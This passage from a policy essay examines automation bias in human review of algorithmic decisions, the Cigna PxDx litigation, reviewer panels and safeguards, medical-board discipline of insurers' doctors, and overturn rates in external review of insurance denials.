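| Severely biased towards non-white candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, Wilson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between its choices and the participants'. Even participants who rated the AI's advice as poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured non-white candidates.

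Participants gave up little by following the AI, because the candidates were about equally good. They may have used it mainly to break ties, so the experiment is a weak test of whether people would accept advice that clearly contradicted the evidence. But employers often choose between nearly equal candidates, and advice that favors the same kind of candidate each time could exclude many people.

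*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

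About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received it from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic program that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed everyone with an AI how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

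The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one. Even when a program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men. The fair program removed that preference, while the generic one led them to discriminate against women. The generic program also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override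 the AI.

The two studies found different results on how readily people follow software, possibly because the applicants in the European study differed in quality and the professionals had money at stake. But in both studies, people were poor at telling good advice from bad. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

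Doctors can also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions some physicians received, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

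Neither expertise nor training reliably protected people from bad automated advice in these experiments. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI made no significant difference in the Washington study, though probably few of its participants were professional recruiters. The European professionals resisted the unfair program's advice, but they resisted the fair program's advice just as much. A 20-hour course on AI did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan, but they had all taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

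Wilson and colleagues also tried a short exercise, of the kind employers use in bias training, that measures unconscious associations by how fast people sort words and pictures. People who did the exercise before choosing candidates were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the exercise should be tested again before anyone relies on it.

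None of these studies tested appeals. An appeal reviewer knows somebody disputes the decision, which may make them more sceptical of the software than a recruiter or doctor with a new case would be.

### PxDx and the limits of a licence

Participants in the Washington experiment had four minutes to make each set of choices. Doctors using Cigna's PxDx system, which didn't require them to open the patient's file, reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. That average comes from company documents that ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on in 2023, and it covers more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022.

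At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take doctors about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months. Insurers therefore have a strong financial reason to let doctors sign denials without reviewing the claims. A law that requires only a licensed doctor's decision may not prevent this, because a qualified doctor can still sign without assessing the claim.

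Cigna disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company says the process does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim. It describes PxDx as a simple, standard way to speed up payment for common and relatively cheap tests that uses no AI or algorithm. In its formal answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

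Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide questions of medical necessity. Whether its PxDx system counts as an algorithm has little bearing on whether a medical director made those decisions. Cigna may still be right that a doctor would learn little from opening the file for a cheap test that plainly doesn't match the diagnosis.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the patients' lawsuit against Cigna to continue. Cigna had argued that it met the plan's requirement because doctors control its PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected a reading of the plan that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" and called it an abuse of discretion. Insurers can therefore lose even under a deferential standard. However, he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume the patients' allegations were true and made no finding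 about what the doctors actually did. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

The judge also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the patients had never had a claim denied through PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers have used this defence in several cases and that patients can find it hard to disprove. External review avoids this problem because it is open to patients whether or not software was involved.

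Another patient left the case in August 2026, so two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were coordinating witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. They proposed finishing the written arguments over a class action by March 15, 2027. The existing schedule put the trial on November 30, 2027, so a court may not decide for some time whether Cigna broke the law.

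### The arithmetic of panels

An obvious response to unreliable reviewers is to use more of them. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time and three reviewers decide by majority. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is right 89.6% of the time, so it makes about half as many mistakes as one reviewer. This assumes the reviewers make mistakes independently, which they won't if all three read the same misleading summary or follow the same outdated guideline.

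Suppose in some cases all three adopt an answer from a shared source, which is also right 80% of the time, and in the rest they judge independently.

| Share of cases in which all three follow the same source | Panel is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% |
| 25% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 84.8% |
| 100% | 80.0% |

If three reviewers always follow the same source, the second and third add cost but no accuracy. A panel can also do worse than one reviewer. If a persuasive but wrong forecast reduces each reviewer's chance of being right to 40%, and they otherwise judge independently, a majority of three will be right only 35.2% of the time.

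Three reviewers are also expensive. It is cheaper to start with two and add a third only if they disagree. If reviewers are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the first two will disagree in 32% of cases, so the average case needs 2.32 reviews. The final decisions are as accurate as those of a full panel. The model act has a similar rule for disputes over experimental treatment, where an IRO that has appointed several reviewers follows the majority and adds another if they split evenly.

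### Safeguards for reviewers

A blind first judgement is probably the easiest safeguard to introduce, because an IRO would only need to change the order in which reviewers see the documents. The reviewer reads the patient's records and writes down a provisional decision before seeing the software's output or the insurer's reasons. They then read the rest of the file, which may contain a fact they missed, and explain any change of mind.

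The evidence for having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the software's advice is indirect, because neither study tested this. In the Washington study, people who had no AI advice chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates, so hiding biased advice would have helped. The European professionals were biased even without AI, and hiding the output would not have changed that. Committing to an answer first wouldn't stop reviewers from changing correct decisions to match the software, but it would create a record of how often they did.

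A minimum time for each case would rule out decisions in 1.2 seconds, but it is a crude tool. Participants in Washington usually had close to a minute for each qualified candidate's résumé and still followed the AI, and a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations in *Human review* to give reviewers manageable caseloads and to log each override of the AI with the reasons for it. These expectations are sensible, but the guidance offers no evidence on how well they work.

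Seeded test cases, which are invented files with known answers mixed into a reviewer's ordinary work, can measure attention more directly. The ICO suggests a version it calls mystery shopping, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. The unsuitable fifth candidate in the Washington experiment served a similar purpose. Participants chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), and the researchers excluded those trials from their results.

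The people who passed this check still followed the biased advice, so an attention test may not detect automation bias. A better test would include a wrong recommendation, as the trial in Pakistan did. For example, it could include a rehabilitation forecast based on another patient's age. One test isn't enough, because a reviewer who accepts half of all wrong recommendations has an even chance of passing it but only a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

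Duplicate review, in which a second person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision, would show how consistent reviewers are. That would be useful in California, where reviewers have ruled inconsistently on similar cases. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time should disagree in about a third of cases. If they disagree much less often, they could be more accurate than that, or they could be relying on the same flawed source.

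Warnings about particular cases have some direct experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw a warning that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a colour-coded rating of the advice in each case, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher, on average, than those who saw only the advice.

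The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. The task may also have been easier than real work, because the researchers planted the errors and the other models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. In real work, models trained on similar medical texts might well make the same mistakes, and doctors would then see a reassuring rating when they needed a warning.

### When reviewers use AI themselves

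Reviewers may use AI both to scrutinise an insurer's decisions and to prepare their own. In its May 2026 position paper, NAIRO says AI may sort a patient's records, build a timeline, match the case to guidelines, check documents for inconsistencies and draft a first summary, but a qualified human must make the final determination. It also calls for continuous monitoring, audit trails and a documented power to override the AI in each case. NAIRO argues that reviewers need to keep up with patients who use AI to appeal and insurers who use it to process claims.

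The experiments give little reason to think that having a person make the final decision is enough. In the Washington study, people made every final choice, but when the AI was severely biased, about 90% of their choices for high-status jobs favoured the same group as the AI did. The training that NAIRO promises may not be enough either, since the faulty suggestions lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a course on AI.

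A summary can mislead by omission, although NAIRO could fairly reply that these experiments tested recommendations, which a summary need not make. If a summary left out a physiotherapist's note that the woman with the broken hip could not yet climb stairs, a reviewer who read only the summary would have no reason to look for the note. A panel would have the same problem if all its members used the same summary.

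Of the tasks on NAIRO's list, preparing a timeline seems safer to give to AI than matching a case to a guideline. A reviewer can easily check a timeline against the original documents, but the choice of guideline may determine the answer. A cautious IRO could let AI organise the records, have the reviewer reach a provisional decision from them, and only then show the reviewer the AI's summary as a check for anything missed. NAIRO's paper neither requires nor rules out this order.

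The audit trails that NAIRO wants could show how often reviewers depart from the AI's draft. If reviewers almost never depart from it, either the drafts are very good or the reviewers have stopped checking them. An independent review organization (IRO) could find out which by planting errors in some drafts.

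## What a ruling changes, and who disciplines reviewers

Even a careful ruling may change very little. When an external reviewer overturns a denial, the insurer has to cover that patient's treatment, but it doesn't have to reconsider similar denials or fix its software, and it usually pays no penalty. A ruling could in principle lead to all of these, but each requires a different power.

| Effect | Power needed | Who has it now |
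|---|---|---|
| Relief for the person | To replace the decision with a binding one | Independent review organizations (IROs); the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, if the customer accepts its decision |
| Reopening similar cases | To find the other people affected and order new decisions | State insurance regulators; the UK's financial regulator; courts, in class actions |
| Correcting the software | To inspect the system and order changes or a halt | EU data protection authorities, for breaches of data law; the US Federal Trade Commission, through settlements and court orders |
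| Sanctions | To fine an organisation or restrict a person's licence | Insurance regulators, for insurers; medical boards, for doctors |

IROs can only give relief to the person who appealed. The bodies that have the other powers rarely hear individual appeals. In 2023, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, got the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to accept a five-year ban on using facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The agency alleged that the system had often flagged innocent customers. If a customer had won an appeal over one false match, the system would have stayed in use.

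Fines can also be too small to matter. Arizona's insurance department fined United Healthcare $364,750 in 2006, then the largest fine in its history, according to KevinMD's *United Healthcare gets caught trying* (2006). The department found that the company had denied more than 63,000 claims without the information it needed to decide them, and had broken rules on notifying doctors and patients. The fine came to less than $6 per denied claim.

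### Why one reversal leaves the software alone

Suppose a faulty program wrongly denies 10,000 treatments a year that cost $1,000 each. If patients appeal 11.5% of these denials and win 80% of the appeals, close to the Medicare Advantage figures for 2024, the insurer pays for 920 treatments and saves $9.08 million on the rest. It would lose that saving if it corrected the program. Even an honest insurer might not notice the fault, because a reversal can mean only that the patient supplied a missing document, and the ruling needn't mention the program.

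The fault could even get worse, because nH Predict bases its forecasts on past patients. If a program like this is trained on the days insurers paid for rather than the days patients needed, each uncorrected denial tends to shorten the stays it forecasts for later patients.

Reversals can also make coverage less consistent, since two patients with the same injury may be wrongly denied the same treatment and only the one who appeals will get it. In *Managed Care's Crimea*, Sage (2003) similarly worried that a uniform appeals system might make access to care less consistent because insurers make decisions so differently.

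### Using rulings to find faulty software

If IROs published their decisions, outsiders could look for patterns. To find a faulty program, they would need to know the insurer, the treatment, the software version and the reviewer's reasons. Decisions reposted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, explain the medical reasoning but refer only to "the Health Insurer". A reader could compare rulings on one treatment, such as bariatric surgery, but couldn't tell whether one insurer kept making the same mistake. There is much less reason to withhold insurers' names than patients' names, which are left out to protect privacy.

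Somebody also has to read the decisions and act on them. A rule could require an investigation once reversals reached a set number. Florida's health department must similarly investigate any doctor with three or more malpractice claims above $50,000 within five years, ProPublica reported in 2023.

A trigger based on how many of a program's denials reviewers overturn needs enough cases to work. Suppose reviewers normally overturn 40% of denials, but 70% of those from a faulty program. If the trigger is at least 14 reversals in 20 cases, a sound program has about a 0.6% chance of setting it off, and a faulty one has a 61% chance. If the trigger is five reversals in five cases, those chances are 1% and 17%. Reviewers heard about 6,000 external appeals of marketplace denials in 2024, spread over many insurers and treatments, so many programs would probably not reach 20 cases in a year.

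Counting the insurer's own reversals as well would help with the numbers and make the trigger harder to avoid. If only external reversals counted, an insurer could keep its total down by giving in to patients likely to ask for external review. Those patients would benefit, but the program would stay in use. Counting only internal reversals would give the insurer a reason to reject more internal appeals.

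Some faults are obvious from a single file. If a reviewer finds that a program took a patient's age from the wrong record, the regulator shouldn't have to wait for 13 more reversals. The law could require IROs to report such faults in insurers' software to a regulator, much as insurers already report doctors. In 1993, Blue Cross wrote to two medical boards about serious problems its reviewers had found in doctors' work, including excessive charges for surgery. The regulator would need staff who could examine the software.

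### Validating the software first

According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025), Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, first argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already regulate coverage algorithms as medical devices because they affect which treatments patients get. One obstacle is that the law exempts some software if a health care provider can independently review the basis for its output.

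Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, proposes a model state law that would bar vendors from supplying a coverage algorithm until it had passed validation, and would require monitoring afterwards. New state Algorithm Policy Offices, staffed by data scientists, biostatisticians, health researchers and civil rights lawyers, would run the scheme. Vendors would have to disclose enough information to support patients' appeals, and private parties could sue to enforce the law.

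Oliva puts these duties on vendors instead of health plans partly because the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) overrides many state laws that relate to employers' health plans. A safety law for software products should have a better chance of surviving, though Oliva accepts that courts could disagree. If they did, Monahan notes, the law would still apply to everyone except self-insured employer plans. She considers that a meaningful improvement, but the exception would still leave a large gap. Federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so the vendor of a program like nH Predict might object on similar grounds.

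Validation would protect people who never appeal, which is its greatest advantage over case review. Testers could compare a program's forecasts with how thousands of patients recovered, and find systematic errors before any patient lost treatment. Vendors can use trade secrecy to prevent such outside testing, as The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* explains.

A validated program could still be wrong about an unusual patient, such as Gene Lokken. The insurer could also misuse it, for example by disciplining staff who depart from its forecast, as naviHealth reportedly threatened to do. Insurers could also dispute the law's definitions. Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm, so it would presumably argue that the law didn't apply. An external reviewer could still correct the denial in each case.

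States could sensibly both validate programs and review individual cases. Testers need examples of wrong denials, and external rulings supply some, although the people who appeal are not a representative sample. Reviewers would learn a program's error rates from the testers. If a state can afford only one, validation probably prevents more harm where a single program decides many similar cases, and case review is better where patients differ widely.

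Oliva dismisses the objection that validation would hold back innovation. If the requirement makes a clinically unsound algorithm unprofitable to sell, she counts that as a success. That seems right, but small vendors with sound algorithms would also have to pay for validation, and her proposal would be stronger if it estimated the cost.

### Medical boards and doctors who deny coverage

An appeal can reverse a denial without anyone asking whether the doctor who signed it did the job properly. State medical boards can examine this if denying coverage counts as a medical decision, and courts have disagreed about when it does.

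In December 1992, John Murphy, the medical director of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, decided that a patient's gallbladder surgery was not medically necessary. Her surgeon operated anyway, and the insurer paid after laboratory tests showed that she had needed the operation. The patient complained to the insurance department, which found no violation. The surgeon complained to the medical board, which subpoenaed records of 20 of Murphy's denials. In 1994 the board voted to send him a letter of concern about "an inappropriate medical decision which could have caused harm to a patient".

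In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), Murphy and Blue Cross argued that he wasn't practising medicine and that only the insurance department could regulate his decisions. The Arizona Court of Appeals ruled against them. It reasoned that Murphy had substituted his medical judgement for that of the patient's doctors, so the board could review it. It added that the insurance department could give patients relief only if an insurer's failures to pay were frequent enough to show "a general business practice", which was little use to a patient with a single denial.

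The letter was public, and the board could use it in later proceedings, but it was not a disciplinary measure. The court ruled four and a half years after the denial.

In *State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts v. Fallon* (2001), the Missouri Supreme Court followed *Murphy* and held that ERISA does not stop a board from reviewing a licensed doctor's medical judgement. Richard Fallon, a general surgeon working for the insurer Prudential, had refused to authorise jaw surgery. Medical Economics reports that Prudential reversed the denial after the patient sent more information, but the complaint to the board continued. The court decided only that Fallon had to attend an interview with the board. It also noted that the patient could not use the board's proceedings to enforce her claim, or sue Fallon for malpractice.

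The best-known ruling on the other side is the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Morris v. District of Columbia Board of Medicine* (1997). The board had refused to license Gregory Morris, a senior Blue Cross executive, because it believed he had already practised medicine without a licence. The court disagreed because Morris only passed on other doctors' recommendations and had no say in the outcome. Morris accepted that helping to shape those recommendations would have been practising medicine, and the court left open the possibility that other insurance executives might be doing so. *Morris* therefore conflicts with *Murphy* less than it first appears.

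It could, however, help doctors who sign denials without reading the file. They could say they exercised no medical judgement and only passed on the software's result, which would give the least careful doctors the best defence. A board could reply that a doctor who signs a finding of medical necessity claims to have made a medical judgement, and that failing to make one is the misconduct. Neither *Murphy* nor *Morris* settles this, because neither involved automated decisions.

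Professional ethics support the board's side of that argument. *Ethical Obligations of Medical Directors* (2022), published by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' association, includes a 1999 report by the AMA's ethics council. The report concluded that doctors who judge medical necessity for an insurer must put patients' interests above the insurer's profits, but may still apply the plan's limits if they do so equally to every patient. The AMA cannot revoke a licence, so enforcement depends on the state boards. According to California Healthline's *HMO Liability*, board officials disagreed in the late 1990s about disciplining insurers' doctors.

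### New guidance from the boards

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) writes model policies that state boards can adopt or ignore. Delegates from its 70 member boards approved guidance on AI in April 2024 (FSMB, 2024). Under it, doctors who use AI remain responsible for the accuracy of their conclusions. But the guidance was written for clinical care. To apply it to an insurer's doctor, a board would first have to treat the denial as a medical decision, as the Arizona board did with Murphy.

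In May 2026 the federation adopted a report on outside influence over clinical decisions, which deals with insurers directly. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy's summary, *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence* (2026), the report calls for state laws allowing only doctors licensed in the patient's state, and in the same or a similar specialty, to decide medical necessity. This would make clear which board was responsible for the doctor. It might also reduce the number of available reviewers, though more than 40 jurisdictions belong to a compact that speeds up licensing across state lines.

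The report also urges boards and other state agencies to act against the organisations and people who set up improper arrangements, rather than mainly against the doctors who work under them. That partly addresses the problem of many hands. A medical board would still need help from an attorney general or insurance regulator to act against a company, and the federation accepts that reforming insurers' reviews requires joint work.

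Later that month, FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI in medicine, especially tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The announcement doesn't make clear whether coverage denials will count as a clinical function. They probably should, because the federation has recommended since at least the 1990s that states define medical practice to include judgements of medical necessity. In June, the AMA also called for audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage decisions, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

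### Immunity and anonymity

The reasoning in *Murphy* should apply to an IRO's doctors too, since they also decide what is medically necessary. But a patient who loses because of a reviewer's mistake has few ways to hold the reviewer to account.

The insurance regulators' model act protects IROs and their reviewers from claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. A patient who loses a treatment because of an ordinary mistake therefore cannot recover damages from them. Presumably, few doctors would otherwise accept a modest fee to decide disputes that one side always loses. The protection covers only damages, so a licensing board should still be able to discipline a reviewer.

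But a patient can hardly complain to a board about a doctor whose name is secret. In *Independent Medical Review Checkup*, Rischitelli criticises California's workers' compensation system for keeping its outside reviewers anonymous while insurers' reviewers have to sign their reports. He examined 595 of the system's rulings and judged 44% of the reversals flawed. That is weak evidence, because only about 48 of the rulings were reversals and Rischitelli works for Conduent, which reviews claims for insurers. His objection to anonymity doesn't depend on those figures.

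Anonymity would, however, keep brokerage firms from striking generous arbitrators off their lists. A state could keep most of this benefit by publishing a permanent code number for each reviewer and giving the names only to the regulator and the licensing board. Anyone could then count a reviewer's rulings, and a patient could complain about a reviewer without knowing the name.

Insurers' own doctors are hard to identify too. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum searched public records in 17 states and found 12 of these doctors with a disciplinary record, several malpractice payments or a single payment above $1 million. They found the doctors through filings, lawsuits and interviews, so the number doesn't measure how common such records are.

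They also describe a contract reviewer for a Colorado workers' compensation insurer who had agreed with the state medical board in 2017 never to perform orthopaedic surgery again, but could still advise that other surgeons' orthopaedic operations were unnecessary. The model act's requirement for an unrestricted licence would presumably have excluded him from external review, but it didn't cover his work for the insurer. The insurer says it no longer uses him.

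ProPublica's *Insurers Continue to Rely on Doctors Whose Judgments Have Been Criticized* reports that insurers kept using doctors after judges found that the doctors had wrongly recommended denying mental health coverage. The doctors were not parties to the lawsuits, so the rulings did not bind them.

### Whether professions police themselves

Professional review relies on doctors being willing to discipline other doctors, and the record of medical boards is mixed. Outside scrutiny seems to have helped the Arizona board that pursued Murphy for a while. Nine of its 12 members were doctors. The Arizona Auditor General (1982) found that the board had improved its handling of complaints and its discipline of doctors with several complaints after a critical audit the year before. But in the year of the vote on Murphy, the Arizona Auditor General (1994) concluded that the board was not adequately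 protecting the public.

A USA TODAY investigation found that medical boards had let thousands of doctors keep practising after findings of serious misconduct, according to IRE's *Thousands of physicians still practicing despite misconduct*. Harris and Byhoff (2017), in *Variations by State in Physician Disciplinary Actions by US Medical Licensure Boards*, found that discipline rates differ roughly fourfold between states. Doctors' conduct is unlikely to vary that much.

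There is little evidence that adding lay members, a common proposal, leads to more discipline. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2010) compared boards from 1993 to 2003. Boards that were larger, had more staff or were more independent of state government disciplined doctors more often. Public oversight made no clear difference. The study can't show whether more discipline meant better discipline. One or two lay members may have little influence on a board like Missouri's, which has eight doctors and one voting public member (Missouri State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts, *About the Board*).

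US auditing is a better test, because public inspection replaced professional self-regulation for the auditors of listed companies. Until 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another's work under a programme run by their professional association, and a firm could usually choose its reviewer. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the start of 2002, just after Andersen's client Enron collapsed. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Only two of the board's five members can be accountants.

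Peer review had some value. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, studied about 1,000 peer review opinions and found that firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after critical ones. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, used an insurer's records of malpractice claims against accounting firms and found that firms with more weaknesses in their peer reviews were more likely to face claims. Both studies show that reviewers could tell better firms from worse ones, but neither shows that the reviews made the worse firms improve.

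The evidence that public inspection improves audits is stronger. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors who were open to the board's inspections with those in countries that refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used the fact that inspections began at different times for different auditors. It found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

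These designs matter because the 2002 law also changed other things, including companies' own financial controls, so just comparing audits before and after it would prove little. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the law and tended to be worse than those that stayed. DeFond and Lennox couldn't fully separate the effect of inspections from the law's other effects.

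Public inspection gave clients less useful information than peer review had. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that clients had responded to peer review reports but did not respond to the new inspection reports. The profession's reviewers had been more lenient than the public inspectors, but they published clearer verdicts. The PCAOB gives no overall grade, and it keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

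A state could combine the better parts of both systems for external review. Practising doctors would re-examine a random sample of closed cases, since they can recognise poor medical judgements that a lay inspector would miss. A public board with a non-medical majority would choose the cases and publish an overall grade for each IRO. Medical judgements are less clear-cut than accounting errors, so the board should look for repeated poor reasoning and not punish a reviewer for one defensible disagreement.

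The case for self-regulation rests partly on such expertise, norms and cost. Doctors may care more about their colleagues' opinion of them than about a regulator's fine, and a profession can use volunteers where a public inspectorate has to hire staff. The PCAOB's annual budget is roughly $400 million. Inspecting a few thousand medical rulings would cost far less but could still add noticeably to the price of each review.

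Professions can also use their powers to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dental board, which consisted mostly of practising dentists, ordered people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by practising members of the profession is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. A medical board that controlled who could review denials could similarly limit the supply of reviewers, which would raise fees and make patients wait longer for a ruling.

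## The record in medicine

Patients in New York usually reach an outside reviewer only after their insurer has refused twice. Independent review organizations (IROs) there overturned 46.7% of 51,394 insurance denials between May 2019 and December 2025. The rate rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025. These figures come from a study by Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as reported by Clark (2026) in *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts*.

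A study in *Health Affairs* by researchers at the University of California San Francisco found almost the same average. It covered 51,236 cases from 2019 to 2023 in California, New York, Oregon and Washington, the four states with public data. Reviewers overturned 46% of the denials, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. This is weak confirmation of the earlier figure, because 33,259 of the cases came from New York and the two studies must largely overlap. Results also varied widely between states, with reviewers overturning most denials in California but upholding more than two-thirds in Washington.

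Other counts are similar. An early survey of programmes in 41 states and Washington, D.C. found an average overturn rate of 45%, according to KFF Health News' *States' Programs To Resolve Disputes Between Patients and Health Plans Infrequently Used*. WHYY reports that Pennsylvania's programme handled 517 submissions in its first year, and reviewers found the insurer wrong in 259.

The New York rate depended heavily on the service the patient sought. Some cases count in more than one row below because the researchers sorted them separately by service, diagnosis and reason for denial.

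| New York appeals about | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Home health care | 78.4% |
| Substance use treatment | 61.5% |
| Mental health care | 60.6% |
| Nervous system and neuromuscular disorders | 53.1% |
| Cancer | 45.1% |
| Treatment the insurer called experimental | 44.0% |
| Drugs outside the plan's approved list | 42.9% |

Without the 6,469 home care cases, New York's overall rate would have been about 42%. A state's rate can therefore rise because more people appeal home care denials, even if insurers get no worse at deciding any kind of case.

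Case mix also complicates comparisons between insurers. Reviewers overturned about 36% of appealed denials at MetroPlus and 85% at Centers Plan for Healthy Living, according to Healthcare Dive. Centers Plan covers a lot of long-term care, and People's Action (2025), a campaign group, puts the overturn rate for New York's managed long-term care plans at 72%. Centers Plan's rate is still above that, but comparing it with MetroPlus makes it look more unusual than it is.

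None of these figures show how reviewers treat automated decisions in particular. The public databases in New York and California list the diagnosis, treatment and result, but they don't appear to record whether software made the denial. Insurers adopted more algorithms and AI while New York's overturn rate was rising, but better-prepared appeals or a change in the kinds of cases appealed could also explain the rise. Regulators could start to find out by requiring insurers to state, in every file they send to an IRO, which software they used and what it recommended.

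### What an overturn rate can show

Bruch and colleagues assumed that reviewers were right whenever they reversed a denial. Even if that assumption holds, an overturn rate covers only the denials that somebody took to an outside reviewer. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, patients take 100 to external review, and reviewers reverse 47. If every ruling is right, the insurer was wrong in those 47 cases and could have been wrong in anywhere from none to all of the 9,900 that nobody appealed. The share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.47% to 99.47%.

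Ten times as many appeals with the same overturn rate would narrow the range only to between 4.7% and 94.7%. A random sample of the unappealed denials would narrow it much more. If reviewers examined 400 of these and found 40 wrong, the overall share of wrong denials would be about 10%, probably between 7% and 13%.

The reasons people don't appeal make it hard to guess how many unappealed denials were right. In a survey of doctors described in the AMA's *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren't there more?*, 62% cited expecting to fail as a reason for not appealing, which might keep weak cases out of the system. But 48% said the patient couldn't wait and 48% said they lacked staff or time, reasons that have little to do with whether the denial was right. People earning $25,000 a year are also 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than those earning $100,000, according to Scholars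 Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*.

An overturn rate near half is also weak evidence that reviewers judge accurately, since reviewers who tossed a coin would overturn 50% of denials. Suppose that 45 of 100 appealed denials are wrong and reviewers judge each case correctly 80% of the time. They would reverse 36 of the wrong denials and 11 of the correct ones, for an overturn rate of 47%. That is close to the true share of wrong denials, although 20 of the 100 patients would have received the wrong ruling, including 9 whose wrong denials were upheld.

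Narrower comparisons are more informative. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* describes 941 disputes in the four-state study that concerned genetic tests for cancer. Reviewers overturned nearly a third of the denials, with rates ranging from 7.3% for melanoma tests to 54.8% for ovarian cancer tests. The researchers suggest that a high rate may mean a coverage policy has fallen behind the medical evidence. An insurer that kept losing disputes over one ovarian cancer test would have good reason to check its policy, whatever its overall overturn rate.

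### California's first decade

The fullest evaluation of external review remains Kelch and Kuhns' study of nearly 12,000 California cases from 2001 to 2010. Annual cases roughly tripled over the decade, and the share of denials that reviewers overturned rose by about ten percentage points, to 46%. That share rose most in disputes over experimental treatment, from about 18% in 2001 to 41% in 2010.

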